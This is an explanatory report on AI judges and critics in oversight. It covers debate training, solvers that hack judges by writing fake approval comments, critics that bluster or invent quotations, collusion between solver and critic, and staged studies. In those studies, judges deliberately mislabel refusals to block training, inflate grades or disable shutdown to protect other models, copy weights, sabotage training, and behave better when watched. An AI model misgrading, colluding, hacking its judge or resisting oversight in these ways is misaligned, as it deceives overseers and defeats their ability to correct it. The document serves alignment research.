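Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions before using critiques on a new kind of task. A developer would label a small sample, compare the critic's accuracy with the judge's, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Comparing accuracy requires ground truth, which developers lack on the tasks where critiques would be most useful.

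### How far the judge follows the critic

In the three successful pairings, the judge's score with a critique was within three points of the critic's own. That is excellent if the critic is honest, but if it isn't, the developer is letting a model it distrusts decide much of the verdict.

Across the code and mathematics tasks, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it should catch that it does catch, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop occurs because critics make more mistakes on harder questions, which the judge also finds harder. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is largely rubber-stamping the critiques, despite their instructions to verify. The high rates of checking in the transcripts don't contradict this, because they cover only correct verdicts.

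The critics in these tests had no known reason to mislead, yet they approved wrong answers more often than they objected to right ones. Depending on the pairing, 7 to 20% of all answers were wrong ones that the critic approved, and 1 to 11% were right ones that it objected to. A critic trying to get a wrong answer accepted would only need to approve it, which would look like an ordinary mistake.

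An untrusted critic's objections are therefore more useful than its approvals. A developer could show the judge only the objections. The critic could still withhold an objection, but the judge would do no worse than if it had graded alone.

### Training a policy against a critic

Elasky and colleagues did not train anything on their judges' verdicts. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used full reinforcement learning to train a policy on a judge's verdicts in competition mathematics. The policy was about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge could solve 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

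The policy wrote a solution as the solver, then argued against it as the critic in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution.

The baseline policy reached a peak accuracy of 72.6% on held-out problems. With the critic, the peak was 74.7%, and a policy trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the policy trained on correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they say this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent evidence.

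The difference after accuracy peaks matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. As the baseline policy hacked the judge, the policy's accuracy and the judge's MCC both fell. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

Transcripts show that the baseline policy, trained without a critic, learned to write comments in its solutions as if it were the judge, or a critic who had already approved them. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic did not develop these tricks, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

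Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. One critique slowed the hacking of this judge, and adding a rebuttal from the solver slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the policy trained under the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and a single critique. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge. A developer could therefore make up for some of an older judge's weakness by getting more argument from the strong model, at least on problems like these.

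Simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one, the policy hacked it faster. Requiring short numbered steps lowered the peak. In preliminary runs, a ready-made critic that did not train alongside the solver did no better than the baseline, so the gains from a single critique at test time may not survive training.

Debate training is also slower. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver.

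Results elsewhere are more mixed. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment in which another group trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to hack the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy, since the untrained model could already solve and judge most of them, which led the other group to restrict the model's reasoning. Kenton and colleagues also cite Gould and colleagues, who approximated training by picking the best of many samples. Adding a critic improved accuracy there, but optimizing the critic added little.

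### Bluster and invented quotations

DeepMind's critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also learned to quibble over the wording of problems. With a 150-word limit, it used bold type and emphatic language. With the weakened judge, it made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question.

In preliminary runs without word limits, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. When the critic always wins, the solver gets the same reward whether its answer is right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably end in a hacked judge unless something restrains the players.

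A critic instructed to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions ended up behaving the same way as one told to attack, because the reward for winning overrode the instruction.

In a blog post on the work, Kenton and colleagues reply that the critic doesn't have to be honest, because the developer deploys only the solver's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney who looks for every weakness in the other side's case. In their view, the critic may lie as long as the solver learns to write correct solutions that withstand attack.

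This reply is fair for training, because the solver still improved despite the critic's bluffs. It doesn't apply to measurement or filtering, where each verdict counts and an invented flaw can get a good answer rejected. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the word limits also have a drawback, since a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain. Weak judges need the most help with these errors.

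The judge may be the bottleneck. A critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. A critic can identify the right answer and still fail to convince a judge whose verdicts are noisy or hard to change.

### Collusion

In DeepMind's experiment, the same model was both solver and critic. Such a model could deliberately hide a flaw in code as solver, then complain only about variable names as critic. The judge would check the complaint, find it trivial, and approve the code. Two different models could do the same if they had similar aims and recognized the opportunity.

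Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that, even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both models are trying as hard as they can to win, and that models that are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude. They plan to start debate training with models that are not misaligned enough to collude, and to rely on the competitive reward to keep collusion from developing. They see the main benefit as prevention, since a policy that is never rewarded for fooling its judge has less opportunity to learn to cheat.

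That reply doesn't help a developer who already distrusts the strong model. For that case, they suggest first training the models to debate, then sometimes running full debates on deployed work to catch bad behaviour. This too requires that the training began before the models had anything to hide.

The researchers came closest to a test when they instructed the models to misbehave. They told the solver to give wrong answers and, in some runs with the weakened judge, told the critic to mislead it. The solver's accuracy started much lower but recovered to about its usual peak, because solving the problem earned reward more easily than obeying the prompt. But the misled judge graded worse, and training did not stop the critic from bluffing. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. An instruction in a prompt is easy to override, and a model with its own aims could behave properly whenever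 the stakes were low.

Models can also slant their arguments to suit the judge without planning to deceive it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models chose which side to argue before a judge with a known point of view. They tended to choose the side the judge was likely to favour over the one that matched their own prior belief.

### Misleading a judge that can check only a little

A weak judge can check only some of what it reads, and a skilled debater can exploit this by making a claim that is true but irrelevant. The judge confirms the claim, comes to trust that debater, and accepts its conclusion. A competitive reward does not prevent this, because it can happen even when both models are trying their hardest to win.

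Debate may not reliably help judges who can't check the facts being debated. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. GPT-5.2's rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. In most of the settings with model judges, debate gave no gain comparable to the human one.

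Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human oversight but doubtful for weaker AI judges. That may be too pessimistic for tasks such as programming, where a judge can trace a program on a suggested input. A judge that doesn't know whether supersonic airliners ever flew commercially can only decide which debater sounds more credible. The strong models in that study were also already right 85% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

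Human judges can be misled too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 participants read AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case. This moved verdicts 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six language model judges, so ordinary arguments would probably have less effect. Only one side used these tricks. In a real debate both might, and the effects could partly cancel out.

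One possible remedy is to use several judges. In the study by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting among human judges raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, but no form of voting or discussion significantly improved panels of language models. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges who started out in the minority gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The pattern reversed when the panels contained different models.

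A critique can also be correct without settling the grade. In pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found solutions that reached the right final answer through an unjustified step. A judge that rejects such an answer because a critic correctly points out the flaw has made a mistake. Kenton and colleagues' judge faced the same difficulty, since it had to rule on the final answer. If a critique showed that the reasoning was faulty, the judge might still have had to solve the problem itself, which is the work the critique was supposed to save.

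None of the successful experiments covered essays or research plans, which have no hidden tests or answer keys. Elasky and colleagues think a critic could still help there by pointing out a single checkable problem, such as an experiment that changes two things at once. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling a plausible argument from a sound one when there is no definite answer to calculate. They suggest training small models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of ground truth. That would be a useful test, but in the experiments on reasoning judges, a policy eventually found a trick that also fooled the stronger judge.

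## Do stronger judges misgrade on purpose?

Some do, at least in staged experiments. The clearest evidence so far comes from tests in which researchers told Anthropic's Claude models, acting as judges, that a correct label would train future models out of behaviour the judges approved of. Most of the judges gave the wrong label most of the time, and some wrote in their reasoning that they did so to prevent that training. Other experiments from 2026 found that judges graded leniently when a model faced shutdown or when the answers were their own, but bias could explain much of that leniency. Stronger judges did not consistently misgrade more than weaker ones in any of these ways.

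### Telling a motive from a bias

A researcher can test whether a judge misgrades on purpose by keeping the work the same and changing the consequences of the grade. Suppose a judge passes a program that has a bug. It may have missed the bug or favored the program's tidy style. But if it fails the same program when nothing depends on the grade, and passes it when a fail would get the program's author shut down, then it can detect the bug and the threat of shutdown changed the grade.

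The judge might still have become more lenient without trying to protect the author, because small changes to a prompt often shift a model's answers and any mention of shutdown could have this effect. The researcher can check this by reversing the consequence, so that a pass would get the author shut down. A judge that is protecting the author will then start to fail the program, while one that is only more lenient will keep passing it.

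A judge's written reasoning can also reveal a motive, although models don't always write down what actually led to their answer.

### Labels that change with their use

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, an Anthropic study, using 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction from its operator, the person or business using it. In ten of them the operator wanted help with experiments meant to distress AI models, and in the other eight with a system for surveilling citizens. Judges had to decide whether the model had followed its operator's instructions. The correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers had labelled the transcripts by hand, and judges from OpenAI and Google agreed with their labels.

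The researchers told all the judges that they were classifiers in their own developer's training pipeline. In one version of the prompt, they added that training would use "non-compliant" transcripts to discourage similar behaviour, so a correct label would make future models less likely to refuse. In another version, they didn't say how training would use the labels. The table shows how often each Claude judge gave the wrong label, over 90 calls per version.

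| Judge | Correct label would discourage refusals | Use of the label not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% |

Many of the wrong labels in the right-hand column look like honest misreadings of the question. The judges usually argued that a model refusing a bad order was obeying some higher instruction. For Opus 4.8, these errors account for about 19 of the 74 points. The other 55 appeared when the researchers added one sentence about what the label was for.

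The researchers also reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals. Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell to 16.7% and Opus 4.8's to 3.3%. A judge that had only become more lenient would not have changed direction like this. But the low rates aren't evidence that the judges were honest, because the correct label now led to the outcome they preferred.

The judges' reasoning is consistent with this. One Sonnet 4.6 judge recognized that the correct label would push future models towards obeying such orders, and called this "a sophisticated attack on the training pipeline itself." Some Opus 4.8 judges described the correct label as a way of changing future versions of themselves.

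The researchers then tested whether the judges had misgraded only because the prompt forced them to choose between two labels. They first tightened the instructions, specifying that a refusal counts as non-compliant even when the reasons for it are ethical. Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7%, and the other Claude judges' fell to between 6.7% and 23.3%. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92% of the time. Mythos Preview gave no valid label in 76% of calls, usually because it deliberately refused. These refusals leave the developer without a label, but the developer can see them.

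With the original instructions and an explicit option to decline, the Claude judges mostly declined. But Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong label in 26.7% of calls and Opus 4.8 in 16.7%, and these rates dropped to 3.3% or less when the researchers reversed the consequence. These cases are the most telling because the judges could have declined but gave a wrong grade instead.

The pattern also appeared in longer tasks. Lynch and colleagues had a model interview another model over many steps, write a report and label what it had seen. When the correct label would discourage refusals, Opus 4.6 mislabelled all ten of its runs and Sonnet 4.6 seven of ten, while GPT-5.4 mislabelled none. When the consequence was reversed, none of the 30 runs were mislabelled. In one run, Opus 4.6 accurately described the refusal in its report and then labelled the model compliant, so it had understood what happened.

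Judges from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels in the 18-transcript test: 14.4% for Kimi K2.6, 12.2% for DeepSeek V4, 11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is weak evidence that they are more honest, because the researchers chose transcripts about subjects that Claude models tend to care about and did not search as hard for subjects that would lead the other models to misgrade.

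A developer who wants to know whether a model followed instructions gets a false answer whatever the judge's motive. Many people would share the judges' objections to mass surveillance, but few people may share the next objection. Another problem arises when the judge and the policy have similar values. In a separate scenario from the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training run it objected to. Lynch and colleagues point out that if a judge shared such an objection and hid the sabotage, the humans relying on it would never find out.

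### Sparing another model from shutdown

A judge may also misgrade to protect the model it is grading. Potter and colleagues at the University of California call this *peer preservation*. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the group placed seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, in a fictional AI company. In one task, the judge scored another model's answers and had information that a score below a threshold would get the other model shut down. The answers deserved to fail, and nobody asked the judge to protect the other model.

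Judges nevertheless raised scores above the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro marked wrong answers as correct and wrote elaborate technical justifications, reasoning that this would keep the other model running. Some judges graded accurately when they believed humans were watching and inflated the scores when they believed nobody was. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would shut the other model down and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

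The study's most striking rates are for actions other than grading. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied another model's weights (its learned parameters) to safety in up to 97% of trials. A developer can't use these figures to estimate how often the same models would inflate a grade.

Researchers who repeated the experiments with five of the models found effects in the same direction in most scenarios, though some rates differed considerably, by more than 20 points for Gemini 3 Flash. They also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested, judges protected humans and AI models about equally.

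This result makes loyalty between AIs a less likely explanation. A general reluctance to harm whoever is being graded fits better, much as a teacher might raise a failing mark that would get a student expelled. Dawn Song, who led the original research, told Kahn that her team does not know the cause. The team's list of possibilities includes role-playing, patterns picked up from training data, an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models.

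Which explanation is right matters to a developer, because a judge that is reluctant to cause harm might grade accurately if it did not know what a low grade would lead to. A judge with a lasting aim of protecting other models might instead look for clues about the consequences, which a capable model can often infer from the task. The experiment also gave the judges a history of working with the model they were grading, including a trust score out of ten, which an ordinary grading prompt would not contain. Judges protected even models they had worked badly with, but less often.

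### Leniency when something is at stake

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested in *Context Over Content* whether one sentence about consequences changes safety grades. They collected 1,520 responses, ranging from harmless to openly dangerous, and asked three open-weight judges whether each was safe. Each judge graded every response four times, for 18,240 judgments in total, once with no stated consequence and once with each of these: low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

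The effect was largest for subtly harmful responses, such as a description of dangerous household chemical reactions that omits safety advice. The table shows the share of these responses that each judge called unsafe on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

| Judge | No consequence stated | Low scores lead to retraining | Low scores lead to shutdown | High scores lead to wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
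| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32 billion | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

The largest fall, 9.8 points, came when high scores would lead to wide release. But on the other safety benchmark, WildGuard, the Qwen judge flagged as many subtly harmful responses as before, or slightly more. Across all kinds of response on the two benchmarks, the share that the judges called unsafe fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 points.

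Gupta and colleagues had expected judges to become stricter when a high score meant wide release, because a harmful model would then reach more people. They take the leniency as a sign of a trained habit of avoiding conflict, not of reasoning about consequences. That seems plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, because a mild grade benefits the graded model under all three consequences, by avoiding retraining or shutdown or by earning a release. The same results would come from judges that become milder when the stakes are high and from judges that favour the model. To tell these apart, the researchers would have needed a condition in which a *high* score led to shutdown.

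The experiment also needed a condition with an equally serious sentence about something irrelevant. The comparison prompt contained only a standard line calling the judge a helpful assistant, so adding any text marked as important could have caused part of a two- or three-point shift.

Gupta and colleagues also report that the DeepSeek-R1 judge never mentioned the consequences in its reasoning across 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal this kind of bias. But they checked the reasoning only by searching for keywords, and the list included ordinary phrases such as "consequence", "permanently" and "I need to be careful". A model reasoning about dangerous chemicals and other harms would probably use some of these by chance, so finding none in thousands of judgments suggests the search may not have worked properly.

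### Do judges favour their own answers?

A developer often has to grade a new policy with a judge from the same family, or with the policy itself. If models favour their own work, those grades will be too high. This bias is difficult to measure because a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* by comparing answers of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer. Each model compared its own answer with others that had nearly the same score, in both orders. The researchers measured how often a model chose its own answer in both orders, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own.

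Eight models favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three did neither to a meaningful degree. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of the pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Among the 13 models that could reliably tell a good answer from a much worse one, six clearly favoured their own answers, four clearly marked them down and three were close to neutral.

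Yang and colleagues found no clear link between capability and fairness. The older DeepSeek-V3-0324 was almost neutral, while the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 strongly favoured itself. A weak judge can also seem fair because its verdicts are close to random. Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama model looked neutral, but it recognized the better answer only 51% of the time, about chance, even when the difference was large.

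The paper calls capable judges that favour their own answers "Machiavellian", but nothing in the experiment shows a motive. Nothing depended on the verdicts, so the researchers couldn't observe whether the preference changed with the consequences. Models may simply favour the kind of answer they write. The baseline doesn't remove this effect, because a preference for long answers, for example, averages out when a judge compares two other models but still favours the judge's own answers if they are long. When four of the biased judges compared answers on five separate qualities and took a majority vote, their bias fell by 31.5% on average, which would be odd if the bias came from a fixed intention to win.

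Other measurements show more consistent favouritism. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. All eight, including those whose answers were among the worst, ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that most judges preferred answers from their own model or family more than humans and unrelated judges did. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that all the judges it tested, which can also process images, favoured their own answers. The bias was relatively strong in some models with four to nine billion parameters and in the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but low in GPT-4o.

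Within a single model family, more capable judges may show less favouritism. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports on the model's abilities and risks, includes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more highly when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the card, the small Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, Sonnet 4.6 showed less, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview showed almost none, under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

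Mythos Preview also gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls where the correct label would have discouraged refusals. A judge can therefore ignore whose work it is grading and still misgrade because of the grade's consequences. A developer who tests only for self-preference would miss this more serious problem.

### What staged experiments can show

In these experiments, researchers write the situation, choose the consequence and count the wrong grades. Keeping the graded work the same lets them show that a consequence can change a grade, but the experiments don't give a good estimate of how often this happens in real grading.

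The rates could be too high because Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the details of their scenarios until failures appeared, and because real judges are rarely told explicitly how a developer will use their labels. However, a judge could infer the use from its instructions, the name of a dataset or the format of its task.

The rates could also be too low, because models sometimes recognize a test and behave better. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in a staged scenario. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to recognizing a test, it resorted to blackmail about 7% of the time.

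A clean result on one subject is weak evidence about others. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave almost no wrong labels about refusals, but in 11 of 20 runs it secretly changed a training run it objected to. A test with too few trials can also miss rare misgrading. If a judge makes no wrong grades in 90 independent trials, its true rate of wrong grades could still be as high as about 3%. A judge that misgraded only one important item in thousands would almost certainly pass such a test.

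### Are weaker judges free of it?

The case for using a weaker judge assumes that a model too weak to plan a deception won't misgrade on purpose, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't fully support this. Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model than Mythos Preview or the Opus models, gave wrong labels about as often as Mythos Preview did. Choosing it as the trusted judge because of its size would have made almost no difference on this test.

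The replication of the peer-preservation study compared five Qwen3.5 models ranging from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters. Smaller models generally did more to protect other models from shutdown, though the rate did not fall steadily with size. Incompetence probably explains part of this difference. The smallest model often failed to read the record of its past work with the other model, and a model that copies a file because it misread the instructions looks the same in the data as one that copies it to save another model. Larger models may also have behaved better because they recognized the test more often.

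Longer reasoning had no consistent effect. Gemini 3 Flash protected other models more when it reasoned longer, while Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 protected them less.

The replication found some sign of the most worrying pattern even in a small model. After its final stage of training, the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 graded honestly under supervision but inflated scores without it about 5% of the time, up from 0.7% at an earlier stage. This is one model and a low rate, so the result could be a fluke.

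Shlegeris proposed testing whether a model can reason through a deception. That test would not rule out deliberate misgrading, because most of these wrong grades needed no long-term plan. The judge read what would follow from the grade and changed the label to avoid that outcome. A developer would also have to check a prospective trusted judge's grades against an answer key while varying their stated consequences.

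Limited ability still provides some protection. A weak judge that reacts to a sentence about training will probably react the same way whenever it reads one, so this kind of test is likely to expose it. A weak judge is also less able to work out the consequences when nobody states them.

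## When is the weaker judge's honest error the smaller risk?

Some strong judges misgrade on purpose in staged tests, while weak judges usually make honest mistakes more often. A developer can choose between them by comparing the expected harm from each. In the illustration that follows, which uses invented numbers, the weak judge does less harm only if the strong judge would cover for a misbehaving policy more than about 58% of the time and sabotage does much more harm than ordinary mistakes.

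### Adding up the harm

Suppose a judge checks everything a policy produces. Most of the wrong outputs are ordinary mistakes, but the policy may also produce deliberately bad ones, such as code with a hidden flaw, and disguise them as good work. The comparison needs these quantities:

- R is the harm if every ordinary wrong output got through.
- H is the harm if every deliberately bad output got through.
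- p is the probability that the policy produces deliberately bad outputs.
- q is the probability that, if it does, the strong judge passes them on purpose.
- fW and fS are the shares of ordinary wrong outputs that the weak and strong judges pass by mistake.
- gW is the share of disguised bad outputs that the weak judge passes by mistake.

The weak judge never misgrades on purpose, so the expected harm from using it is

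fW × R + p × H × gW

The expected harm from using the strong judge is

fS × R + p × H × [q + (1 − q) × fS]

The square brackets contain the share of bad outputs that the strong judge lets through. With probability q it passes them all on purpose. Otherwise it grades honestly and passes a share fS, as it does with ordinary mistakes. The weak judge is therefore better when

p × H × [q + (1 − q) × fS − gW] > (fW − fS) × R

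The left side is the harm from sabotage that the weak judge prevents, and the right side is the extra harm from its ordinary mistakes.

If fW = 0.30, fS = 0.05, gW = 0.60 and q = 0.8, the brackets come to 0.8 + 0.01 − 0.60 = 0.21, and the right side is 0.25R. The weak judge is then the smaller risk when p × H exceeds 0.25R / 0.21, or about 1.19R. With a 1% chance of sabotage (p = 0.01), H would have to be more than about 119 times R.

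If q is below 0.58, the strong judge stops more sabotage than the weak one, even allowing for the times it misgrades on purpose, so the expression in brackets is negative. The strong judge is then the better choice whatever the stakes, and raising H increases its advantage.

Even when the weak judge is the safer choice, the difference may be small. With p = 1% and H = 200R, the expected harm is 1.50R with the weak judge and 1.67R with the strong one. If q were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the strong judge's figure would fall to 1.10R. Even a completely honest weak judge can prevent at most 40% of the harm from sabotage if it passes 60% of disguised outputs.

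The formula leaves out the risk that a strong judge will misgrade a policy that has done nothing wrong, as the Claude judges did when they mislabelled refusals in the tests by Lynch and colleagues. A developer who expects such cases should add this risk to the strong judge's side of the comparison.

### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time, starting from the values above with q = 0.8.

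| Change | Weak judge wins once p × H exceeds | Strong judge always wins if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19R | 0.58 |
| q = 0.6 | 12.5R | 0.58 |
| q = 1 | 0.63R | 0.58 |
| gW = 0.30 | 0.49R | 0.26 |
| gW = 0.75 | 4.17R | 0.74 |
| gW = 0.90 | never | 0.89 |
| fW = 0.10 | 0.24R | 0.58 |
| fW = 0.60 | 2.62R | 0.58 |
| fS = 0.15 | 0.65R | 0.53 |

The weak judge's ordinary error rate, fW, affects how high the stakes must be for it to be the better choice, but not whether it can be the better choice at all, which depends mostly on q and gW. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the required stakes tenfold. At q = 0.8, a weak judge that passes 90% of disguised outputs is the worse choice whatever the stakes.

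Benchmarks usually measure fW and fS, so a developer who looks only at benchmark accuracy learns nothing about gW. The value of gW is probably well above fW, since Claude Haiku 4.5 fell much further behind Sonnet 4.5 on the answer pairs that Li and colleagues used to trigger judges' biases. An untrusted critic could reduce fW without reducing gW.

The formula favors the strong judge by assuming that, when it grades honestly, a disguised output is no more likely to fool it than an ordinary mistake. In 2026, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository during a cybersecurity exercise that accidentally had internet access. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly stated that the environment was simulated. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read models' reasoning and found that they would have missed this incident because the reasoning persuaded them too. If an honest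 strong judge passed 30% of disguised outputs, the weak judge would be the better choice once p × H exceeded 0.96R, and the lowest q at which this could happen would fall to 0.43. But a disguise that fools a strong judge probably fools a weak one even more often, which would raise gW as well.

The better choice of judge also depends on how the developer responds to a caught attempt. Suppose the policy makes five attempts, the weak judge has an independent 40% chance of catching each, and the harm occurs only if all five get through. The weak judge would miss all five only 8% of the time, so it would be the better choice at much lower stakes, about 0.35R. If nobody follows up on a caught attempt and one success is enough to do the harm, at least one attempt would get past the weak judge 99% of the time. The strong judge would then be the better choice unless q was also about 99%. Real attempts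 would be less independent than this example assumes, because a policy that has found a consistent blind spot would use it every time.

### Routine scoring and high-stakes decisions

Sabotage poses little risk to a developer who uses a judge to score a chatbot's everyday replies. If H is twice R and p is 1%, then p × H is 0.02R. This is far below every threshold in the table, so the strong judge is the better choice.

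The weaker judge can become the smaller risk when a single bad output does great damage. Suppose the judge reviews changes to the software that monitors the developer's other AI systems, and a hidden backdoor would do 1,000 times as much harm as all the ordinary bugs combined. With p = 1%, p × H is 10R, and the weaker judge is the smaller risk if q is 0.8. If the backdoor would do 10,000 times as much harm, the weaker judge is the smaller risk once p exceeds about one in 8,400.

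High stakes alone don't favour the weak judge, because H matters only relative to R. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI argue that ordinary errors in AI safety research could be catastrophic. They imagine a developer using AI agents to estimate the probability that its next model is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own objective. Even if none of the agents scheme, their research could contain errors that reviewers miss. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and tip off the model being tested. Later results expose such mistakes in most fields, but here the developer might release a dangerous model before anyone noticed. R could therefore be almost as large as H for this work, and the more accurate judge would be the better choice at most values of p.

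The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, also separates honest failures from scheming, but notes that failing to catch sabotage is generally worse, because a saboteur aims its errors at the safety work. His view and that of Bowkis and colleagues can both be right, since one act of sabotage may do more harm than one mistake, while mistakes are far more numerous.

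R also depends on how the developer uses the grades. It is small when the developer only wants an average score, because correcting that average with a human-graded sample removes much of the weak judge's error.

### Judges that share the policy's training

q is the probability that the strong judge covers for the policy *given* that the policy is producing sabotage, and it is easy to underestimate. If the same company trained both models in much the same way, whatever went wrong with the policy has probably gone wrong with the judge too. Suppose that one training run in 50 produces a model with hidden aims. The judge, considered alone, has a 2% chance of having them, but that could easily rise to 80% once we know that the policy does. A developer who used 2% for q would choose the strong judge at any stakes.

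But shared aims alone don't make q high, because the judge must also recognize the disguised output and choose to pass it. If each of these three conditions has an 83% chance of holding, given the ones before, q is about 0.57, and the strong judge is still the better choice in the original example.

The staged tests by Lynch and colleagues give a rough range for q, where a judge's rate of wrong labels is q + (1 − q) × f and f is its rate when nobody states the consequences. Their figures imply a q of about 0.80 for Claude Mythos Preview when it judged refusals by another Claude model. The four judges from other developers gave so few wrong labels that their q can't have been above 0.15. The way the researchers chose the subjects probably exaggerates this difference, and covering for a refusal is very different from covering for sabotage.

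There is much more evidence on whether models make the same honest mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

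A judge without an answer key tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. All nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test. Goel and colleagues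 also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

More recent models also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that on RewardBench, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, had an average error correlation of 0.56 and made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07. Some of the 0.56 may come from wrong labels in the benchmark, since accurate judges would all be marked wrong on those items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges on a panel were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that errors remained correlated across two different kinds of judge, even with each company's more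 capable version.

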